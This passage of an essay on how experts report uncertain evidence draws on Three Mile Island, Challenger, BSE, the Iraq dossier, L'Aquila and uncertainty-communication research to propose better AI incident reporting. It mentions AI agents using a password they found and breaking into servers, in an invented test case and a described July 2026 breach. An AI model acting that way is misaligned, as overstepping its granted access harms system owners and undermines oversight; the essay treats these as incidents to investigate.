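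The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did little better. On Friday morning, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour directly above the Three Mile Island plant. NRC staff in Maryland had just calculated that a leak could produce the same level on the ground, and they took the reading as confirmation. The figure they received was correct, but it came without the information about where the crew had measured it. Senior staff advised the state to evacuate people. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979) later described the information behind this advice as "fragmentary and partially erroneous".

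During the Three Mile Island accident, Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Governor Dick Thornburgh that no evacuation was needed. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a copy of the commission's account from the local watchdog group TMIA, Hendrie suggested only that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh advised everyone within ten miles to stay inside. He also asked for a single expert he could rely on, and President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official.

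#### The hydrogen bubble

By the weekend, the main worry was a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel. Hydrogen needs oxygen to explode, and radiation was splitting the reactor's water into both gases. On Sunday, NRC officials including Roger Mattson agreed that the bubble was already 5% oxygen, enough to burn, and that the share was rising by about one percentage point a day. At that rate, it would reach 11%, enough to detonate, in about six days.

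Victor Stello, another NRC director, thought the calculation was wrong. Reactors of this type normally run with extra hydrogen in the water, which recombines with the freed oxygen before the oxygen can build up. National laboratories and the Navy's reactor specialists agreed with Mattson, but they had accepted the same mistaken assumption, so their agreement was not independent support for it.

Mattson and Stello met Denton in an airport hangar minutes before Carter landed. Mattson told the President's Commission that Stello said, "I can't prove it yet, but I don't believe it." Denton took neither side and told the president that the experts were uncertain. The experts at the plant phoned reactor manufacturers and other specialists, and by three o'clock they were convinced that Stello was right.

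Three NRC commissioners in Maryland did not yet know this. Shortly before four, they decided that the governor should probably evacuate everyone within two miles, and they dropped the idea only after one of them phoned Hendrie. The NRC did not tell the public or Thornburgh that day that it had made a mistake, partly because its experts were still not absolutely certain. People had heard about the danger even though the experts had been no more certain of it.

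Most of the error in the hydrogen scare came from the experts' own calculation, not from people retelling it, so even an aide who copied Mattson's figures perfectly would have passed on a false alarm.

#### What one spokesman changed

The commission credited Denton's arrival with improving communication between the plant and NRC headquarters. His arrival also gave the governor and the president an adviser who could question people on the spot. But once the governor's office turned its attention to Denton and other federal officials, the state almost stopped giving local officials useful information. The head of Pennsylvania's emergency agency was no longer invited to the governor's briefings. Dauphin County, overwhelmed with calls about the bubble, threatened to order its own evacuation at nine on Sunday morning. Scranton agreed at two in the morning to meet its officials, and one of them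 said he was "totally shocked" by what he found.

The President's Commission concluded that the accident's most serious health effect was severe mental stress, to which the NRC's mistaken warnings had contributed.

### Challenger (1986)

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential inquiry, the physicist Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

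The engineers disagreed with each other too, as the estimates for the main engines show.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of a failure caused by the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

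Engineers at the shuttle engine's manufacturer estimated a failure risk less than one-thirtieth of the estimate from engineers at NASA's Marshall center, so technical training did not guarantee a high estimate. Feynman started his estimate for the boosters from earlier solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Over the whole program, the shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle, or about 1 in 68.

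Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not decide between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, which would be strategic distortion, as in the cheap talk model. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers, an explanation that requires no motive to distort.

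Managers also treated earlier successful flights as proof of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but the chance of that was about 79% (0.99^24) even if the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, compared with almost 100% if the risk was 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio was therefore only about 1.3 in the managers' favour, so the safe flights should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

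The flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded some O-rings to a depth of a third of their radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the erosion was evidence that nobody understood the joint. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. By her account, both engineers and managers took part in it, mostly while following the rules.

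#### The charts on the night before the launch

On the evening before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA spoke by telephone with Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters. Thiokol's engineers sent 13 charts and advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers at Marshall Space Flight Center replied that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

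Thiokol's managers recommended launching Challenger. Their one-page statement still acknowledged that cold would make the O-rings harder and called the temperature data inconclusive, so it kept some of the engineers' concerns but reversed their conclusion. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not tell the officials who made the final launch decision about the original advice against launching or the engineers' continued opposition.

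Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. None of their charts showed the damage on all earlier flights in order of temperature. The presidential inquiry had already shown why the undamaged flights needed to be included. The flights with damaged rings showed no obvious temperature pattern on their own, but all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would have damage is about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the inquiry chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data.

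Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied to Tufte with Wade Robison and others in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They wrote that the engineers did not have the ring temperatures for all the flights that night, and that Tufte's graph mixed ring temperatures with the air temperature forecast for the launch. Tufte had also combined erosion with gas leaking past the rings, although the engineers were mainly worried about leaks, which had been worst on the coldest flight.

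The reply to Tufte is convincing about blame. NASA's managers understood that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and a better chart might not have persuaded managers who wanted proof of danger before they would delay. But Tufte is right that the undamaged flights were evidence. They correspond to the 197 uneventful runs in the invented password case, and alarmed and sceptical readers both need to know about those runs.

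### BSE in Britain (1986–1996)

In 1986, British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Nobody could quickly find out whether people could catch it, because related diseases take years to cause symptoms. A committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

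The official inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, found that ministers and officials cited the Southwood report for years as scientific authority for the first half of that sentence and seldom mentioned the second. They also kept citing it as the evidence changed, for example after a domestic cat developed a similar disease in 1990. That year, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his young daughter a burger in front of television cameras. She refused because it was too hot, as Hugh Pennington recalls in *The BSE Inquiry* in the London Review of Books.

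In March 1996, the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in ten people. Within days, the European Union banned exports of British beef. The disease, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people in Britain.

*Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the inquiry found the government had not deliberately lied. The government believed its own reassurances, and it wanted to prevent panic and protect beef exports. A speaker in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001) blamed a lack of trust in the public's ability to understand uncertainty, and quoted Phillips as saying that the object of the government's presentation "was sedation".

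The reassurance about beef was a distortion at the time because ministers claimed more certainty than Southwood's committee had. This is true even though far fewer people died than some scientists had feared in 1996, and an individual's risk from eating beef may well have been small. The inquiry judged that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and trusted later government statements about risk less, but it did not measure trust.

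The reassurance also did more immediate harm. In 1989, the government banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food but played down the ban's importance for public health. The inquiry thought this made slaughterhouses and inspectors less careful about enforcing it. A company that publicly calls an incident minor may likewise make its own staff less careful in responding to it.

### Intelligence on Iraqi weapons (2002)

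In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to make its case to Parliament and the public. The dossier drew on secret assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which summarises intelligence for ministers. In 2004, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, compared the dossier with those assessments.

In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee described its intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes as "sporadic and patchy". In August, it added that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons work since late 1998. The government's dossier on Iraq's weapons, published that September, did not make these limits clear. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

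In his 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons, Lord Butler concluded that the judgements in the government's 2002 dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence, but not beyond them. He found no deliberate distortion, but he considered it a serious weakness that the dossier left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee had overseen the drafting, so the caveats were lost when much the same people rewrote their own assessments for a different audience. Those assessments were supposed to inform, but ministers wanted the dossier to persuade.

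The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original intelligence probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier didn't specify this. The Sun newspaper ran the headline "Brits 45mins from doom" about a supposed threat to British troops in Cyprus. Butler thought the claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it referred to. The intelligence service later doubted the chain of sources behind the claim.

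American intelligence agencies also produced a classified and a public version of an assessment that October. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had left out phrases such as "we judge" and some of the agencies' disagreements. Members of Congress could read the classified version, which ran to more than 90 pages. But the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past its five-page summary.

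In a September 2002 dossier, the British government said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's caveats about the evidence. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of these weapons. Including the caveats would not have corrected the error, because the committee itself believed Iraq probably had some, but it would have given readers a reason to be less confident and to change their minds sooner. Lord Butler, who led a 2004 review of the intelligence, was surprised that neither policymakers nor intelligence staff re-examined it in early 2003, when United Nations inspectors kept finding little. British and American agencies have since tried to standardise the meaning of words such as "likely".

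### L'Aquila (2009)

In early 2009, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila in central Italy. On 31 March, a panel of experts met there to advise the national civil protection department. Several thought a major earthquake was unlikely but said they could not rule one out. Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television interviewer that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and had agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

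Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk badly and giving false reassurance, though many foreign headlines described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

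Viewers heard an official give a reassurance and attribute it to scientists who had not yet met. The scientists would have had a better chance of correcting it if they had published their own statement right after the meeting. An evaluator faces a similar risk after an AI incident if a company summarises the evaluator's findings before the evaluator publishes them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

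Most emergencies leave no time to build expertise, so governments need advisers who already know the subject. The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board.

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, usually began with a request from a committee chair. If OTA's board approved the request, staff assembled a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, then drafted a report and sent it to further reviewers. The final report set out options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. OTA produced about 750 reports and other studies, many of which took more than a year.

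In 1983, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed research on lie detectors when the Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely on government employees. It found some evidence that they worked in investigations of specific crimes, but very little research on whether they worked for screening employees. The review thus included the caveat most relevant to the decision, because the government was planning to use them for screening.

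Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, after Republicans won both houses and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Critics called it slow and said that other bodies could do the work, and some conservatives had distrusted it since its sceptical studies of Reagan's missile defence programme. Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA had adopted neutrality to survive among legislators who disagreed. Neutrality may also have left it with few passionate defenders when the cuts came.

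There is little evidence of what Congress lost when the Office of Technology Assessment closed. Ban and colleagues provide one of the few measurements, finding that researchers testified less often to two committees after the closure. The other evidence is largely the opinions of former staff and members, since nobody can observe the same Congress with the office still open. Congress still had the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies, and the Government Accountability Office now does some technology assessment. The more specific loss was probably a group that could spend a year on one question and whose reports both parties had commissioned.

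The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would have been too slow to help the House members who wrote to OpenAI within weeks of the July 2026 breach. It could have explained earlier what logs developers keep and which caveats matter in tests of AI agents, and later set out options for a bill.

### Can advice be purely technical?

Roger Pielke, a political scientist, treated the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as a model for advisers. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he distinguished four roles. A "pure scientist" publishes findings and takes no interest in how they are used, and a "science arbiter" answers factual questions from policymakers. An "issue advocate" argues for a particular policy, and an "honest broker" sets out a range of options and leaves the choice to others.

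Pielke thought the right role for an expert depends on how much people agree about values and how uncertain the facts are. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so a forecast may settle what to do, but more science is unlikely to settle a dispute over abortion, where people's values differ. He was most critical of "stealth" advocates, who present a policy they favour as if science required it. An evaluator who testifies that an incident "proves" the need for a licensing law would fit this description. The evaluator could avoid this by openly arguing for the law or by presenting other options as well.

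In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and law, had already raised a serious difficulty for this view. She examined scientists who advised American regulators on chemicals, pollution and drugs, and found that they could not avoid policy judgements, such as how much evidence was enough and which studies counted. Advisers and officials negotiated where science ended and policy began, and advice was often most effective when they negotiated this well.

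Deciding whether to evacuate the area around Three Mile Island involved a factual question, whether oxygen was building up, and a judgement about how small a chance of an explosion would justify moving thousands of people, some of them from hospital beds. An adviser who told the governor only that "evacuation is unnecessary" would have answered both without separating them. An evaluator of AI agents likewise makes a judgement when deciding whether "finish at any cost" is an unusual instruction or roughly how customers talk to their agents.

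Honest brokers can still be useful, even though Jasanoff's argument makes it doubtful that any adviser can be neutral. OTA's procedures fit her account fairly well because they brought interested groups and both political parties into the negotiation. An adviser can separate facts from judgements as far as possible and state who made the judgements. For example, a legislator who reads "The agent used the password in three of 200 runs, and we consider that too many" can accept the count but disagree that it is too many.

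### What carries over to AI

In the historical cases, public employees often had the direct evidence, or a public body could demand access to it. With AI, the developer often holds nearly all of the evidence.

| Case | Who held most of the direct evidence | Who else could check it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The plant's operator | NRC staff at the plant |
| Challenger | NASA and Thiokol | Senior NASA officials, had anyone told them to ask |
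| BSE | Government vets and laboratories | Outside scientists, as far as officials shared material |
| Iraqi weapons | Intelligence agencies | Members of Congress, for the American assessment, and later UN inspectors |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's logs of its own systems | Three outside investigators, for six days |

The lesson about undamaged flights applies to AI almost unchanged. Developers have less excuse than NASA for ignoring it, because they can often repeat a test a thousand times in a simulated network, while NASA could not launch another thousand shuttles to measure the risk. A legislator can reasonably ask for the number of runs, the number of failures and the instructions the agents received. A long record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for the shuttle, because developers replace their models every few months.

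Legislators can also learn from Thiokol to ask about dissent. A company's witness can truthfully report its official position while its engineers disagree. A senator could ask what objections, if any, the staff who read the logs raised to the company's statement. The witness might not answer fully, but the question would make silence about a known objection harder to defend.

Corrections should reach everyone who heard the original warning. The NRC failed to do this after its warnings about the hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island, even though it controlled its own announcements. With AI incidents, the mistaken account may come from a company, a newspaper or a senator, so no single body can withdraw it.

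Relying on one technical spokesman, as the government did at Three Mile Island, would work poorly for AI incidents. Denton worked for a regulator with legal power over the plant, and his colleagues could inspect it. One of them, Stello, could also challenge the hydrogen bubble calculation using general knowledge of reactor chemistry. An outside AI researcher can't use general knowledge to determine what a developer's agents did on a particular weekend. If legislators asked for a single authority on an AI incident, they would probably get someone from the company or someone dependent on its logs. Having one spokesman might then hide the lack of independent evidence instead of resolving a disagreement.

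The BSE and Iraq cases are closer to AI incidents in which the government itself holds secret evidence, such as the cryptography findings of December 2026. Even when officials have good reasons for secrecy, legislators can ask for a summary that gives an assessment's limits beside its conclusions and is short enough that they will read it. The American assessment of Iraq shows that giving legislators access to a long document may change very little.

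The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, a programme it began shortly before the Three Mile Island accident and expanded afterwards. Inspectors with similar standing access to AI developers' logs would give a government spokesman information independent of the developers during an AI incident. But they could also come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside, as NASA's engineers and managers both came to accept O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident. Rotating inspectors between companies, as the NRC does between plants, would reduce that risk, but the inspectors would know less about each company's systems.

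## How technical staff can state uncertain evidence faithfully

The engineers who read the logs cannot control what a press officer, reporter or aide does with their account, but they can choose wording that is easier to repeat accurately. Many experts worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Psychologists have tested this repeatedly, though almost always on the general public.

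### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The best-known tests are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw just one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

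| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either kind of trust. Across four experiments combined, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw a real article about unemployment. Those who saw the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians no less.

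The vague sentence also contained less information than the range. Readers learned that the figure might be wrong but not by how much, so their drop in trust wasn't necessarily a mistake. An engineer who knows the range but writes only "there is some uncertainty" loses readers' trust unnecessarily.

The team also found that halving or doubling the range did not change how uncertain people thought the figure was, much as officials tend to neglect the width of confidence intervals. Adding just the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty.

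Later reviews broadly agree that admitting uncertainty does little to reduce trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Only seven of the studies were free of major methodological problems, and most used invented communicators. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles. It found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly, while disagreement among experts and numerical uncertainty made people's attitudes slightly less favourable without affecting credibility. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they shouldn't be counted as independent results.

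An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, ran experiments on vaccines and extreme weather with about 1,600 people. Admitting uncertainty lowered people's trust in evidence that matched their beliefs and raised their trust in evidence that contradicted them. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such difference for immigration figures, perhaps because their messages were less controversial. If the newer result holds for legislators, hedging an account of an incident will make it more believable to a senator who doubts that AI agents are dangerous, but may make it less believable to one who already fears them.

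Admitting uncertainty early also seems to protect trust when the findings change. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which a vaccine turned out to be less effective than a government representative had announced. Trust in the representative fell less among people whose first message had been uncertain. Batteux and colleagues conclude in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* that unwarranted certainty can help at first but do damage later. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, report a similar effect in an experiment with 800 people. In the invented password case, a company that wrote "three runs so far, and the number could rise" would probably lose less trust when its investigators found eleven.

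### Words, numbers and rounding

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and gave it a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who worked on the review, later said that this meant about 30%, but readers at the White House took it as approval. A footnote in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, cites an account that Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

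"Fair" is a verbal probability, a word used in place of a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also uses such words but defines each one. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at an American university to read 13 IPCC sentences and estimate the probability the IPCC's authors meant in each.

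The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers in one test thought it meant less than 70%. When the text gave no numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as less than 10%, was 33%. A company that calls a repeat of an incident "very unlikely" might therefore leave half its readers thinking the chance is a third or more. The test probably exaggerates this problem somewhat, because one of the "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative.

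Volunteers who could open a table of the definitions did only slightly better. Printing the range beside the word helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the intended range from 53% to 41%. Verma, Howgego and Padma report on the news site SciDev.Net that in a later study in 24 countries, 27% of people interpreted the words correctly when they appeared alone, and 40% did when they appeared with numbers in brackets. Budescu suggested that many people were still letting their own opinions about the climate influence their interpretations.

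An IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for the change. He told SciDev.Net that none of the policymakers from 195 countries who attended a report's launch had seriously objected to the wording. But a policymaker who misreads "very unlikely" as 33% won't object, because they don't know they have misread it.

Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them to the categories that common phrases imply, including phrases recommended to intelligence analysts. The forecasts consistently became less accurate, which is evidence against the usual criticism that numbers suggest more precision than anyone has. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies early warning of atrocities, that precision helped most with very rare events.

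The reason is easiest to see with the usual measure of accuracy, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says r, the expected error is

p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

If an event has probability p and staff report it as r, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − r)², and only the second term comes from rounding. Rounding 70% to 67.5%, the midpoint of a category running from 55% to 80%, raises the expected error by only 0.3%. But if an agent breaks into a server once in every 1,000 runs and staff put this in a category whose midpoint is 3%, the expected error rises by 84%. "Likely" may therefore be adequate for the theory that the agent found the password in a log file, provided that readers know the word's range, but "rare" is a poor substitute for "one in 1,000" in reporting how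 often the agent breaks in.

The forecasters answered questions that had clear answers by a set date, but the reason an agent did something may never be known. The tournament is therefore stronger evidence for using numbers in predictions than in explanations.

Friedman and two other colleagues also tested how national security professionals respond to numerical probabilities, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Professionals given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information than those given words. But when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. An engineer's "70%" may therefore be useful to a legislator and still be too confident. Asking two investigators for separate estimates before they confer would at least show how much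 their estimates differ.

### Keeping probability and confidence apart

In 1951, the CIA's office for national estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, told a State Department official that this meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) proposed a fixed vocabulary with a numerical range for each term. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that numbers gave a false impression of exactness.

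American intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version includes a similar table.

| Term | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Not used | 80–95% | Over 90% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | Over 66% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | Under 33% |
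| Very unlikely | Not used | 5–20% | Under 10% |
| Almost no chance or exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | Under 1% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while a climate scientist would call it only "likely". AI researchers have no shared scale, so a legislator can't look up what they mean by "likely". This is another reason to print the number each time.

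ICD 203 and the IPCC also have analysts rate their confidence separately from the probability that a claim is true. The confidence rating describes how good the evidence for that probability is. IPCC authors choose one of five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* similarly distinguishes uncertainty about a figure from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it.

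Two probability estimates can be equal but deserve very different confidence. Suppose one developer's agent misuses a password in 3 of 200 runs and another's in 30 of 2,000, a rate of 1.5% for both. Each developer then runs 200 more tests and finds 11 more cases. The first rate more than doubles, to 3.5% (14 of 400), while the second rises only to 1.9% (41 of 2,200). A legislator who had seen only "1.5%" for both agents could not have known that the first figure was much more likely to change.

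Merging confidence with probability also creates ambiguity. "We have low confidence that the agent will do this again" could mean that a repeat is improbable or that nobody has good evidence either way. Under ICD 203, analysts should therefore not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Separating them makes each statement clearer, but it also makes the confidence level easier to drop. In 2023, the US Energy Department judged, with low confidence, that the COVID-19 pandemic had most likely started with a laboratory leak. The Wall Street Journal put "most likely" in its headline but mentioned the low confidence only in the article.

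According to *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people respond to evidence with no quality label much as they respond to evidence labelled high quality. Labelling evidence as low or uncertain quality makes them trust it less and use it less in decisions. If an investigator reports weak evidence without mentioning its quality, people will probably trust it more than they should.

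Plain words seem to work better than official labels. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, gave Americans and Norwegians summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Among those who got a plain explanation of how uncertain the benefit was, 37% of the Americans and 53% of the Norwegians understood the uncertainty, compared with 21% and 42% of those who got no explanation. Medical reviewers' standard terms helped less in the United States and not at all in Norway. Margins of error helped too, but roughly two thirds or more of the people who saw one still misunderstood it. An aide is probably better served by "This estimate is shaky because it rests on three runs" than by "low confidence".

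### How air accident investigators report

Air accident investigators also face pressure to explain an event before they understand it, so they publish the facts first and the causes later. Under international rules, they should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final report within a year. If the final report takes longer, they should publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

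In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. A month later, the US National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary report with physical evidence that four bolts meant to hold the panel had been missing, but it did not yet state a probable cause. In June 2025, the board concluded that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

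Investigators used marks on the panel and a photograph taken at the factory to infer that the bolts were missing. Even a preliminary report therefore contains some interpretation, but readers can see the evidence for it. At the scene of a major accident, one board member usually briefs the press, much as Harold Denton did at Three Mile Island, and declines to guess at the cause.

AI investigators could immediately copy the practice of separating facts from causes, but the timetable would be harder to copy because a developer may replace the model before a year-long inquiry ends. They might need to publish interim findings every few weeks, with the risk that aides treat each one as final.

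The NTSB also lets the manufacturers and airlines involved join an investigation as "parties" and contribute technical knowledge, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the limits on what the outside investigators could see.

### An investigator with power to compel evidence

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI called for a similar body for AI in September 2026. *'Urgency Is Real'*, an article on the left-leaning news site Common Dreams, quotes their Guardian essay at length. They want a federal agency with the staff to investigate serious AI incidents and the authority to compel documents and testimony. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise, and that the only people known to have examined the July breach did so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face had examined its own logs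 without OpenAI's consent, but those logs could not show what the agents had done inside OpenAI.

Other proposals differ mainly in who would investigate. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a special committee of both houses, mainly because of the danger of automated AI research. Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) calls on the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. The Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) supports mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation before companies deploy agents.

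Congress can already issue subpoenas, so a lack of legal power is only part of the problem. Liu reported that Sam Altman declined an invitation to the September hearing, but the committee could have tried to compel him to attend. A permanent agency would mainly add time and skill, because a senator with five minutes for questions can't do the work of an engineer with six months and access to the logs.

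The most obvious objection is cost. The NTSB has around 400 staff and a budget of roughly $140 million a year, and an AI agency would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Arnold and Llerena would limit the workload by having the agency open investigations only on "clear triggers", but these would be hard to set. If they required deaths or huge losses, as some reporting rules do, the agency would have had no reason to investigate the July breach.

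Companies could also object that investigators might leak trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat a break-in. Arnold and Llerena suggest legal protection for some confidential information. In aviation, US law stops the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish relevant parts of the transcripts. An AI investigator could similarly publicly describe an agent's reasoning but withhold the flaw it exploited.

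The objection about voluntary disclosure is harder to answer. A company that expects investigators to seize its records may keep fewer of them, or have lawyers run its internal inquiry so that it can claim legal privilege. In Dye's model of disclosure, a company can stay silent more easily when it is known to have fewer records. Investigators also can't compel a company to hand over evidence that doesn't exist. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the NTSB asked Boeing for records of the work on the panel, and Boeing could not find any. Lawmakers who create an investigator for AI incidents would therefore also need to require companies to keep logs.

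Aviation sustains some voluntary reporting by separating it from enforcement. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for those who report promptly. AI engineers could have a similar channel, though far fewer people at a company would know about a given incident, so removing names may not hide who reported it.

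An investigative body can get results without the power to compel cooperation. The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, modeled partly on the NTSB but without subpoena power, and dismissed its members in January 2025. In 2024, the board reported on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had publicly described how the attackers had probably obtained a crucial key. It later found no evidence for that explanation, but corrected the statement only after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily and the report still criticized it severely, but a company with more to hide might not cooperate.

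If every newspaper and senator relied on an official investigator's report, all their accounts would share one source, and a mistake in it could spread further than one in a company's press release. Publishing the evidence with the findings, as the NTSB often does in its public dockets, would let outsiders catch some errors.

### Rewriting an incident notice

Technical staff don't need a new agency to write a better first account. In the invented password case, the company might publish a notice like this:

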